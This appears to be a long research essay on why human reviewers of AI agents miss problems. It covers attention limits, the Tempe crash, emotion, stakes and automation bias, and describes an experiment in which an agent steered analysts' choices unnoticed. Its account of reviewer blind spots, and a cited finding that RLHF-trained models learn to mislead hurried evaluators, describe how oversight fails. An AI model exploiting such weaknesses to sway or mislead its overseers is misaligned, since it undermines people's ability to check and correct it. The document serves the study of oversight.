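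In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added waiting times to the fan-out calculation, which estimates how many drones one person can control. In their simulation, this lowered the estimate by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators failing to notice that a drone needed them, and less came from queues. Even when the drones managed themselves and called on the operator only for exceptions, the estimate fell by 36%. A 67% cut would reduce six coding agents to two, though nobody knows whether coding agents behave like drones in this respect.

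### The 2018 crash in Tempe

A reviewer who supervises only one machine can also lose attention. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 findings, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. It then waited one second before acting, because Uber had built in a delay to keep false alarms from causing needless emergency manoeuvres. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had been looking down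 towards her phone, as she had repeatedly throughout the trip, and looked up about a second before the impact.

The Board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Some months before the crash, it had also gone from two people in each test car to one.

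Watching a phone at the wheel is arguably misconduct, and a more responsible operator probably would have solved the problem in this case. But a system that seldom needs its supervisor leaves that person with little to do for long periods, and an employer who relies on every supervisor to resist distractions night after night is relying on something people are bad at.

The alarm was no substitute for watching, because the system could warn the operator only about dangers it had detected, and it detected this one too late. Coding agents that ask for permission only when they classify an action as risky have the same weakness. If an agent mistakes the production database for a test copy, it may not ask. A coding agent's great advantage over a car is that it can usually stop in the middle of a task and wait for as long as the reviewer needs.

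### Agents and attention at Anthropic

At Anthropic, agents already wait a lot. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of the company's own workforce, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck for what agents produce. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed interactively were running for six hours for every hour the employees worked. The Financial Express article *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the company's research organisations.

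Neither ratio measures how many agents a person watches at once. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that the company assumed a 40-hour week for people and added up running time for agents, including the subagents to which an agent hands parts of its job. One request that runs ten subagents for an hour each counts as ten hours, though the person may look only at the combined result.

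Accounts differ on what the waiting figure of about 80% measures. Business Today and Diario TI describe it as the share of session time that agents spend waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes it as the share of delays that come from waiting for a person, which is a weaker claim. The first version is more likely, since Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also reads the study as finding that agents spend more time waiting than working.

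An idle agent isn't a problem for oversight. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. But the employee quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline plainly felt pressure from all the waiting sessions, and the easiest way to shorten the wait is to review the agents' work less carefully.

People can't carefully read everything their agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees in each department would need to read a week of their agents' output at 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports 12 hours for marketing and communications, 26 for legal, policy and trust, and 43 for finance and accounting. The figure for engineering and research was 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. That is over six million words per person, and someone reading for 40 hours would get through about 9% of it.

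That 9% may be less worrying than it sounds, because much of what an agent writes on the way to a result probably needs no human reader, just as nobody reads every line of a server's logs. Diario TI also reports that the study found no difference between human and agent code in several signs of later correction or deletion, although the study acknowledged that these signs don't capture everything. They are a weak test of oversight, because nobody corrects a defect that nobody has read, and one destructive command among a million harmless ones would hardly change an average.

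Employees have responded by spending more of their effort on managing agents. Business Today reports that setting up, directing and supervising agents rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Some employees have built an agent to sort other agents' requests, or have one agent review another's work. Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, so many requests must reach people during meetings.

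The agents also do little to help people decide what to look at first. One engineer complained that agents sound as alarmed when they need minor help as when something has gone badly wrong. Hochstein connects this with *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, a 2004 paper in which Klein, Woods and colleagues argued that an automated partner needs some model of what the people around it are doing and trying to do. Without one, an agent can't judge whether its question is worth an interruption. If every request looks urgent, the reviewer has to open each one to find out which are, and doing so causes most of the delay in resuming their previous task.

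Anthropic says in its own study that it is an unusual company, and it sells these agents. Its engineers are surely near the extreme in how many agents they run. The finance figure is perhaps more informative about other workplaces, because 43 hours already exceeds the working week and the department doesn't write software for a living.

### Rationing checks under time pressure

When people don't have time to check everything, they choose what to check and how carefully. Dissanayake and colleagues asked 12 regular users of AI (eight students and four working professionals) about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. The participants said that how much they checked depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. "When I am rushing, I am more mindless," one said, because the task just had to get done. Another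 said they wouldn't use the output directly if the task was important.

Like skipping approvals, this rationing can be sensible, but it fails when people misjudge the stakes or don't realise they are doing it. One interviewee knew they were checking too little and called it a problem of discipline. Another said that when they were really busy, they might not notice at all. Being busy seems to leave people without the attention they need to notice how little they are checking.

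The interviews are weak evidence about how much hurry matters, since they rest on what a dozen people remembered. The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* didn't compare hurried reviewers with unhurried ones, because its participants could move on whenever they were satisfied with their code.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect of time pressure could be. In the simplest models of perception, a person collects independent pieces of evidence at a steady rate, so sensitivity grows with the square root of the time spent looking. For Reviewer A, the better of the two reviewers compared earlier, halving the time per request would cut d′ from 2.85 to about 2.0. If A still refused 2.2% of safe requests, the catch rate would drop from 80% to 50%, or to 28% with a quarter of the time.

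Reading a script differs from making out a blurry picture, though, because what a hurried reviewer misses depends on which parts they skip. Checking the database name takes two seconds and may be the only check that matters. A reviewer who carefully reads only the first half of a script will miss any problems in the rest.

In 65 of the experiment's 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did at least one check beyond the one that the study required. In 23 of those tasks, the extra checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40, participants tested something that the task's requirements suggested might go wrong, and the tests produced evidence of the defect in 35 of these. Generic checks are quick and usually find nothing wrong, which must make them very attractive to someone in a hurry.

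Hurried checking can do lasting damage when people are rating outputs for training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that models trained on such ratings can get better at convincing time-limited evaluators without getting better at the task.

A visible failure can make people check an agent's work more carefully, but a single success afterwards may undo most of that effect. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

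Feedback on their own work seems to have helped participants more. Halfway through, they saw how their first three solutions had turned out. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They did extra checks on about 91% of tasks in both halves, but more of their second-half checks targeted something that could actually be wrong, and they more often understood what the results meant. Some of this improvement may be due to ordinary practice or suspicion of the experiment. One participant correctly concluded from the feedback that the questions might contain a trap, and checked more thoroughly from then on.

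## How mood, stress, distress and personal stakes change a reviewer's judgement

A reviewer with plenty of time and no interruptions can still misjudge an agent's work because of how they feel or what they want to be true. A reviewer is emotionally involved when they have feelings or interests that could affect their judgement, whether or not they notice.

In *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love*, Gino and Schweitzer (2008) distinguish incidental emotion, which comes from an earlier, unrelated experience, from integral emotion, which comes from the situation at hand. If the database administrator is still angry about a quarrel at home when she reads the agent's request, her anger is incidental. Her emotion is integral if the material under review disgusts her, which makes her want to stop looking, or if she dreads cancelling the demonstration she promised for four o'clock, which makes her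 want a particular answer. A reviewer can also grow fond of an agent or enjoy its flattery, but these feelings depend largely on how the agent behaves.

Mood, stress, distress and personal stakes could each change how carefully a reviewer checks requests, how well they tell dangerous requests from safe ones (sensitivity), or how much evidence they need before refusing one (response threshold). In the main experiments on emotion and judgement, people guessed strangers' weights, chose between gambles or screened X-ray images. None of them supervised AI agents, so applying the results to reviewers is an extrapolation.

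### Anger, fear and gratitude

Whether a bad mood makes a reviewer more suspicious seems to depend on the mood. In *Fear, anger, and risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) found that fearful people judged risks pessimistically and made cautious choices, while angry people judged them optimistically and took chances, much as happy people did. They suggest that this is because each emotion leads people to interpret events differently. Fear goes with uncertainty and a lack of control, while anger goes with certainty and a sense of control, which an angry person carries into the next decision.

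If so, an angry reviewer would see less danger in every request, so they would refuse fewer requests, both safe and dangerous. Their measured response threshold would be higher, with no loss of sensitivity.

The finding has held up only in part. Lu, Efendić and Feldman, in *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments*, repeated the first three of the original paper's four experiments with 780 Americans online. The predictions held for people's overall optimism and for their optimism about good events and about events that are hard to predict or control. They failed for optimism about bad events and for the choice between a safe option and a gamble. The failure on bad events matters for oversight because a reviewer is mostly estimating the chance of something bad. These experiments also compared people with angry or fearful temperaments, so they can't show that making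 a reviewer angry changes their judgement. Only the original fourth experiment tested that, and Lu and colleagues left repeating it for later work.

The effects of fear and anger may also depend on where the risk comes from. In *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, people wrote about something that made them afraid or angry, then made choices for substantial amounts of real money. Fearful people were more cautious than angry ones with lotteries, as expected, but less cautious when the risk lay in what another person might do. It is unclear whether a reviewer would treat an agent's action like a lottery or like another person's choice, since it is neither.

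An approval request also resembles advice, since it puts forward a course of action that the reviewer can accept or not. In Gino and Schweitzer's two experiments, people estimated the weights of three strangers from photographs. They then watched a short film clip that showed a man suffering unfair treatment, a man receiving an unexpected favour from his co-workers, or fish on a coral reef. Afterwards they estimated the same weights again, this time with what they believed were another participant's answers in front of them. The experiments measured how far people moved towards those answers:

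weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Scores range from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it completely. For a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Influence of Emotions on Advice Taking and Emotional Intelligence as Potential Moderator*, Kalker (2020) ran a similar test online, but induced the emotions by having people recall and describe an experience of their own.

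| Average weight of advice | Anger | Neutral | Gratitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gino and Schweitzer, first experiment (109 people) | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Gino and Schweitzer, second experiment (107 people) | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Kalker (152 people) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The gap between gratitude and anger in the first experiment was 1.66 standard deviations, which is very large for a film clip of under four minutes. In Kalker's data the gap was about 0.17, and she found no significant difference between the groups. With around 50 people in each group, she could easily have missed a modest effect, but she would almost certainly have detected one close to the original size. People in her neutral group felt about as grateful as they felt neutral, which undermines comparisons with that group but doesn't affect the comparison between gratitude and anger.

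Rechecking the 2008 results looks impossible. Many Co-Authors, a project that collects information on the data behind Francesca Gino's joint papers, lists her as involved in collecting the data for both experiments. Schweitzer reported that he never had the raw data and doesn't have the data needed to reproduce the results. GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reports that Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 after allegations of academic misconduct. *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (Byrne, 2025) reports that she denies committing any. The 2008 paper is not among the four at the centre of the allegations.

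Even taken at face value, the two lines of research conflict on how anger affects reviewers. Lerner and Keltner's results suggest that an angry reviewer underestimates the danger and approves more often, while Gino and Schweitzer's suggest that anger makes a reviewer trust the proposal less and refuse more often.

It is also unclear whether trusting the proposal less would be a mistake. The advice in the 2008 experiments was always within 10 pounds of the truth, so the people who relied on it most did best. In the first experiment, grateful people's final estimates were off by 13.6 pounds on average, compared with 17.3 for the neutral group and 19.4 for the angry group. If the advice had been bad, gratitude would have made people's estimates less accurate. Because nobody received bad advice, the experiments couldn't measure whether emotion affects people's ability to tell good advice from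 bad, which is the ability a reviewer most needs.

Other reported effects of emotion have also been smaller when retested. *Many Labs 5* repeated a study of how people bargain with an angry partner and found an average effect one ninth the size of the original. There is very little evidence to support sending every angry reviewer home.

### Good moods and stress

Stephanie Merritt studied a situation closer to the reviewer's in *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions* (2011). Participants watched film clips chosen to put them in a good or bad mood, then screened X-ray images with the help of a fictitious automated system. Happier people liked and trusted the system more throughout the task. Early on, only liking predicted how much people relied on the system, and later, trust did. Their beliefs about its accuracy had no significant direct effect on reliance at any point.

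A cheerful reviewer may therefore need more evidence before overruling an agent, at least at first. But the result doesn't show that cheerful reviewers miss more errors, because relying on a system more often is an improvement if the system is usually right. Merritt manipulated only people's mood, not their liking or trust, so the link between those two and reliance could have other causes.

Stress probably does more damage, because it narrows what people look at. J. A. Easterbrook proposed in 1959 that highly aroused people use fewer cues, so they keep up their main task but miss things at its edges. Weltman, Smith and Egstrom (1971) tested this on people in a pressure chamber who believed they were undergoing a simulated dive, though the pressure never changed. These participants did as well as a comparison group on a central visual task but noticed fewer lights at the edge of their vision.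 A reviewer's main task is reading the command, so a stressed reviewer may miss a sign of trouble elsewhere on the screen, such as the line showing which machine the command will run on.

Narrowed attention can also help. Chajut and Algom (2003) found that people under stress were better at naming the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word itself. Stress may therefore do little harm to a reviewer who is already attending to the right information.

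Stress also makes people stop looking too soon. Giora Keinan (1987) had 101 students solve multiple-choice problems on a computer, threatening some of them with electric shock. The threatened students more often answered before considering all the options, and they went through the options less systematically. They had no time limit, so a lack of time doesn't explain the difference. A stressed reviewer could similarly approve a twelve-step script after reading only four steps, even with enough time to read the rest.

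### Distress at the material under review

People who label training data or check automated content moderation see a great deal of disturbing material, which people who supervise coding agents seldom see. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* (2023) that workers in Kenya who labelled text for OpenAI read between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some describing child abuse and torture in detail. One worker had recurring visions afterwards. Spence and colleagues (2024) surveyed 213 digital workers, including content moderators, and found more psychological distress among those who saw distressing material more often. The link was weaker among people who had supportive colleagues and heard that their work mattered.

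Surveys of this kind measure workers' health, not how well they judge. Distress could plausibly reduce effort, because someone who finds an image unbearable has a strong reason to decide quickly and move on. Over months, it could also weaken the reaction that helps a person notice something is wrong.

There is some direct evidence of blunting, though it comes from milder material. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) sent 607 Americans text messages with headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, people rated wrongdoing they had read about repeatedly as less unethical than wrongdoing that was new to them. More repetition generally made them more lenient, and fading emotion played a key part in this effect.

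Someone can read a description carefully, understand it and still be less bothered by it than they were the first time. This differs from habituation to a warning box, which people stop reading. For a reviewer, being less bothered amounts to having a higher response threshold.

Repetition also made invented headlines seem truer. It may affect professional moderators in a similar way. Casey Newton reported in *The Verge* (2019) that some people who moderated Facebook posts in Phoenix had come to believe the conspiracy theories they were reviewing.

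One remedy is to soften the images. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), at Google, tested greyscale and blurred images in a live review operation, measuring the reviewers' emotions, speed and accuracy before and after. Greyscale significantly changed the emotional impact of the work and was easy to introduce. Reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with, presumably because blurring also removes evidence they need.

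Das, Dang and Lease (2020) compared six designs with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They found that interactive blurring, which lets people choose what to reveal, could reduce the emotional impact without making people slower or less accurate. A reviewer can often recognise a beach scene while it is blurred, and needs to uncover only a small part of a doubtful picture. But these workers did short tasks, so we can't tell from the trial whether blurring prevents blunting over a year of moderation.

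Softening disturbing material for reviewers depends on knowing which details matter to the decision. Removing colour from a photograph is fairly safe because colour seldom affects whether the photograph shows violence. The equivalent for text would be to read a summary instead of the original, but the summary may leave out the disturbing sentence that breaks the rules.

### A stake in the outcome

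A deadline, pride in a project or fear of blame gives a reviewer a reason to prefer one answer. The simplest way to model this is to treat it as a change in what mistakes cost. A reviewer who weighs costs rationally refuses a request when

probability of danger × cost of a miss > probability of safety × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that approving a dangerous action does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. The reviewer should then refuse whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.1%. If a deadline makes every refusal feel ten times as harmful, the reviewer's cut-off rises to about 1%.

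The same deadline does far more damage when the reviewer doesn't understand the agent's work very well and so has low sensitivity (d′). If Reviewers A and B both followed the rule and refusing came to feel ten times as bad, their thresholds would move by ln 10 / d′ standard deviations, which is about 0.8 for A and 3.8 for B. A's catch rate would fall from 80% to about 51%. B would refuse almost nothing, because B's impressions are so vague that almost none would be alarming enough to justify refusing.

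A stake can also change how people read the evidence. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the same file on a road accident, assigned one the role of the injured motorcyclist and the other the role of the defendant, and offered both a bonus for accurately predicting what a judge would award. When people knew their role before reading the file, the motorcyclists predicted about $18,600 more than the defendants, despite the bonus. When they learned their role only after reading it, the gap was about $6,900. People had the same interest in the result either way, so much of the bias must have come from how they read the file.

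The administrator already knows about the four o'clock demonstration when she opens the agent's log. If that knowledge leads her to explain away warning signs, she raises her threshold for calling a request dangerous and also becomes worse at telling dangerous requests from safe ones, because the dangerous ones have more warning signs to explain away.

Pride has a similar effect on a reviewer who chose the agent or planned the project. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students played an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. After a division did badly, students who had backed it themselves gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, while those who had taken over from someone else gave it about $9 million. F. David Schoorman (1988) found a related bias in real workplaces. Supervisors rated employees more favourably if they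 had supported hiring them, and less favourably if they had opposed it. Someone who argued for buying an AI agent is in much the same position when judging its work.

Fear of blame can make a reviewer refuse too much or approve too much. In a survey by Studdert and colleagues (2005), 93% of 824 physicians in high-risk specialties in Pennsylvania said they practised defensive medicine, for instance by ordering tests that the patient didn't need. Reviewers who expect blame for any damage an agent does will probably be overcautious too, and refuse too much. But many reviewers hear complaints every time they hold up the work and hardly ever hear about a bad approval, so fear of blame gives them a reason to approve.

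Guilt can also affect which mistakes a reviewer looks for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which twelve experienced graders checked marks that an AI system had given to students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. One grader concentrated on answers with full marks, which seemed the most efficient way to find mistakes, but felt terrible about taking points away: "I screwed them up." Another looked for students the system had wrongly failed and enjoyed the work more, reasoning that extra points don't hurt anyone.

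A grader who follows that feeling will catch marks that are too harsh and miss marks that are too generous. An overall catch rate would hide this difference, so anyone measuring such a reviewer needs to count the two kinds of mistake separately. The workshops were meant to produce ideas for better software and can't show how common this is.

Graders also felt differently about responsibility. One group felt they owed it to the students to have a human answer for the grades, and connected this with feeling bad about the task. A participant in another group felt safer because they could share responsibility for the result. Sharing responsibility is easier on the grader, but someone who believes the system shares the blame may also check less.

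### Should a reviewer feel nothing?

The claim that the ideal reviewer would have no feelings about the work depends on three premises: that feelings change reviewers' decisions, that these changes are for the worse, and that reviewers could do without feelings and lose nothing.

There is good evidence that personal stakes change decisions, reasonable evidence that stress does, and weak evidence that a passing mood does. Someone worried about a reviewer's objectivity should therefore probably ask whether the reviewer is facing a deadline before asking whether they have had a quarrel at home.

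Whether feelings make decisions worse depends on their source. An integral emotion may carry a lot of information about the request, but an incidental one carries none, so it can improve a decision only by luck, as gratitude did when the advice happened to be good. *All Negative Moods are Not equal* describes a proposal by the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore that people often evaluate something by asking themselves "How do I feel about it?" This shortcut is sensible when the thing being evaluated caused the feeling. For example, an experienced administrator may feel uneasy about a command before she can say what is wrong with it.

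Some evidence from nurses suggests that such unease can be worth acting on. Romero-Brufau and colleagues (2019) had hospital nurses score how worried they were about each patient during ordinary shifts. Across more than 3,000 patients, high scores predicted deterioration within the next 24 hours. The worry was probably useful because the nurses were reacting to small signs they had noticed, such as a change in breathing or colour.

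Unease is a less reliable measure of how likely the danger is. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that people's feelings about a risk often differ from their considered estimate of it, partly because feelings respond to how vividly they can picture the outcome. A reviewer can easily picture a command with "delete" in it going wrong, but may feel calm while approving a setup script that quietly sends data to an outside server, because that harm is harder to picture. Unease is a good reason to check an action again, but feeling calm doesn't justify ending the review.

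Concern for the people affected helps make reviewers look carefully, so the premise that they would judge just as well without feelings is the weakest of the three. Sterz and colleagues' account of effective oversight requires the reviewer to want to reduce the risk, and a person who cared about nothing would not want to.

A radiology study presented in 2008 offers some evidence that concern affects effort. Yehonatan Turner and Irith Hadas-Halpern attached a photograph of the patient to each scan. Radiologists said the photographs made them feel more empathy, and they reported some abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan. Three months later, the same radiologists reread those scans without the photographs and failed to report about 80% of these abnormalities. But the researchers had picked scans on which the radiologists had reported such abnormalities the first time, so the radiologists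 would probably have reported fewer the second time even with the photographs. The true effect of the photographs could be much smaller than this figure suggests.

Reviewers of an AI system also link their motivation to concern for the people it serves. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors who spent three months reviewing conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and mostly couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. The thought of helping students made it seem worthwhile, and one tutor complained that the lack of any visible effect gave the impression that tutors "don't actually care" about students. One called correcting the assistant's bad behaviour "a dopamine hit". The study didn't measure how many problems the tutors caught, so it doesn't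 show whether concern affected their accuracy.

Richards and Gross (2000) found that people who hid their reactions to upsetting images remembered less of what they were told about them. People who tried to view the images with the detachment of a medical professional didn't show this memory loss. A moderator who is told to hide their reactions may therefore take in less of the case.

Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, suggest that reviewers should learn to examine their own motives, because people inevitably project desires and fears onto the systems they use. This is more realistic than expecting reviewers to feel nothing, but the paper has no data on whether such training works. Babcock and colleagues' experiment suggests that learning to do this would be hard, because people misread the file even when reading it fairly would have earned them money.

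The argument does support a narrower rule of keeping people with a strong interest in one answer out of the decision where possible. A colleague with no part in the administrator's demonstration can still care whether the customers keep their data.

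## How the agent itself sways an attentive reviewer

Suppose the administrator hands her review to a colleague who is rested, has nothing else to do and doesn't care about the demonstration. The agent is now archiving inactive customer accounts, and it proposes to count a customer as inactive after twelve months without a login. The colleague would have counted from the customer's last purchase if somebody had asked him beforehand, but nobody did. He reads the whole proposal, thinks about it and approves it.

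He may have relied on the recommendation instead of weighing the evidence himself, which is automation bias. Unlike automation complacency, this can happen to someone who checks everything. He may have anchored on the first answer he saw, so that he considered ten months and fourteen but never thought of purchases. The agent may have persuaded him with a good argument, perhaps that the login records are more complete. Or he may have become attached to an agent that thanks him warmly for every correction, and been reluctant to send its work back.

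Only the argument about the records bears directly on which accounts are inactive. The recommendation is also evidence if the agent is usually right about such things, but the thanks are not.

### Recommendations and first answers

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft whose gauges were always accurate. Some students also had an automated aid that occasionally failed. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students took it about 65% of the time. Complacency alone could explain why students missed events. Following a wrong recommendation is closer to automation bias, though some of these students may never have looked at the gauges.

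Wrong suggestions mislead experienced reviewers too, though less often than inexperienced ones. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got about 20% right and very experienced ones about 46%. The Transmitter describes another study, of 50 professional mammography readers, in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six readers is a very small sample, but the result is some evidence that skill doesn't make a person immune.

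People can anchor on a number they have no reason to trust. In a demonstration by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although the wheel's number clearly had nothing to do with the answer. A reviewer who distrusts an agent may therefore still use its number as the starting point for their own estimate.

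People are also bad at recognizing their own anchoring. In an experiment that The Transmitter recounts, researchers manipulated the listing prices of houses and asked estate agents and undergraduates to value them. The listing price influenced the agents just as strongly as the students, even though the agents had seven to nine years of experience on average. The students admitted this influence, but the agents largely denied it and said they had based their valuations on the house and the neighbourhood.

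An agent's answer can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* summarises five experiments by Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi, who asked 3,132 people difficult questions and always let them answer "I don't know". Some participants saw AI suggestions, all deliberately wrong. They said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI, were about a third as accurate, and were nearly twice as confident. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. This matters for oversight because a reviewer who admits to not knowing would pause the agent or ask someone else.

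### When following the agent is reasonable

It can still be rational to follow an agent that is better at the job. Suppose an agent gets 95 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, a reviewer working alone gets 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 23 decisions, with the agent right on 19 and the reviewer right on 4. A reviewer who has to settle each disagreement without further information should side with the agent.

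But a reviewer who always sides with the agent catches none of its five mistakes, so the company gains nothing by paying for the review. The reviewer is more useful if the 23 decisions on which the two disagree get a second look, because these include four of the agent's five mistakes. This works only if the reviewer first reaches their own answer and holds it long enough for the disagreement to show. If the agent wins the reviewer over in 60% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, only 1.6 of its five mistakes will get a second look on average.

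The arithmetic also holds only if the reviewer can see the agent's mistakes. In Anthropic's pilot experiment *Project Deal*, AI agents made deals on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. People whose agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 got objectively better outcomes than people whose agents ran on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The people with the weaker model couldn't see the better deals they had missed, and a survey afterwards found that they hadn't noticed their disadvantage.

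Hidden mistakes also make an agent seem more reliable than it is, because people judge how often it is right from the mistakes they have noticed. So following an agent is reasonable when it is right more often than the reviewer on that kind of decision, and when someone would have found out if it weren't.

Many decisions have no right answer to discover. For example, whether to count inactivity from the last login or the last purchase depends on what the company wants the archive for. The agent can't be right more often than the reviewer about such a choice, so its greater accuracy elsewhere is no reason to let it choose.

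### The experiment with 50 analysts

Experts who hand work to an agent supposedly keep these decisions for themselves, an assumption that Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) set out to examine. The full account of the experiment is by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

The researchers recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. According to the news agency Mediafax, 50 of them worked with Claude Code running the model Claude Opus 4.8, and the other 11 chose to work without an agent. Each analyst had data on a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme and had to recommend extending or ending it.

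Each analyst had to make four choices between defensible options. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) lists the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the results for each. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice, which the analysts didn't know. The researchers told the agent to argue for its option as well as it honestly could, without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence went against it.

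| Choice | Options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | By production, or every farm equally | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels, or changes over time (difference-in-differences) | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members, or only enrolled farms | 81% |

The average is 86%, compared with about 50% for an agent with no influence. If the four choices were independent, about 55% of analysts would have followed the agent on all of them (0.92 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.81), compared with 6% by chance. All four design choices would then have been determined at random in roughly half of these studies.

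Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. They reversed themselves 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. Hearing an agent agree probably makes people surer, so the 6% is likely lower than the rate at which they would change their minds on their own. The gap therefore reflects the effects of both disagreement and agreement, but it is still large for people who already had an opinion to defend.

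A separate coin flip set what the agent favoured in the final recommendation, where its influence looked weaker. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it didn't. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points in their main analysis (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid points out that a simpler analysis that didn't adjust for participants' characteristics gave a p-value of 0.037, and that both p-values come from one-sided tests, which are easier to pass. Analysts were also 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that clashed with their own estimate when the agent favoured it, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.110).

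The agent had already influenced the analysts' final decision through the way they calculated the number behind it. By the time they recommended extending or ending the programme, they had that number and a target to compare it with (a productivity gain of 3–4%, according to Obozrevatel), so there was less left to decide. In an exploratory analysis, the options that the coin had picked for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more popular one. A company that asks a person to sign off only on the conclusion would miss most of this influence.

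The analysts' own accounts didn't reveal the agent's influence either. They remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, though the agent had influenced them about as much as it influenced those who gave it more of the credit. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% ever mentioned the agent. Analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident as those who didn't.

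The 15% figure doesn't necessarily indicate guilt, because people who are asked why they chose a method normally give the reason and leave out where they heard it. But an auditor who read these justifications would have believed that a thoughtful expert had made the decision independently.

### Persuaded, or just going along?

TecnoAndroid fairly objects that people can follow a convincing and methodologically sound argument without giving up their intellectual independence. Every option in the experiment was defensible, so no analyst made a wrong choice. The experiment therefore can't show overreliance in the usual sense, where a person abandons a right answer.

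It does show that the arguments worked for whichever option had been selected by coin flip. If the analysts had been weighing both cases, the better option should have tended to win regardless of the coin. They had heard only the best case for one option and didn't know it was one-sided, so they had no reason to discount it. People routinely discount what a salesman tells them, even if every word is true, because they can guess what he left out.

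Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along. Anchoring could also have produced the same figures. The repeated arguments suggest persuasion, but people can adopt an argument to justify something they have already accepted. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives reason to take that possibility seriously, because it found that adding explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

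The experiment covered one task, one profession and one model, and the cooperative was fictional, so nobody knew it well or had anything to lose from a bad choice. The researchers also deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their effect. An agent that sets out both options, or has no preference between them, should influence people less.

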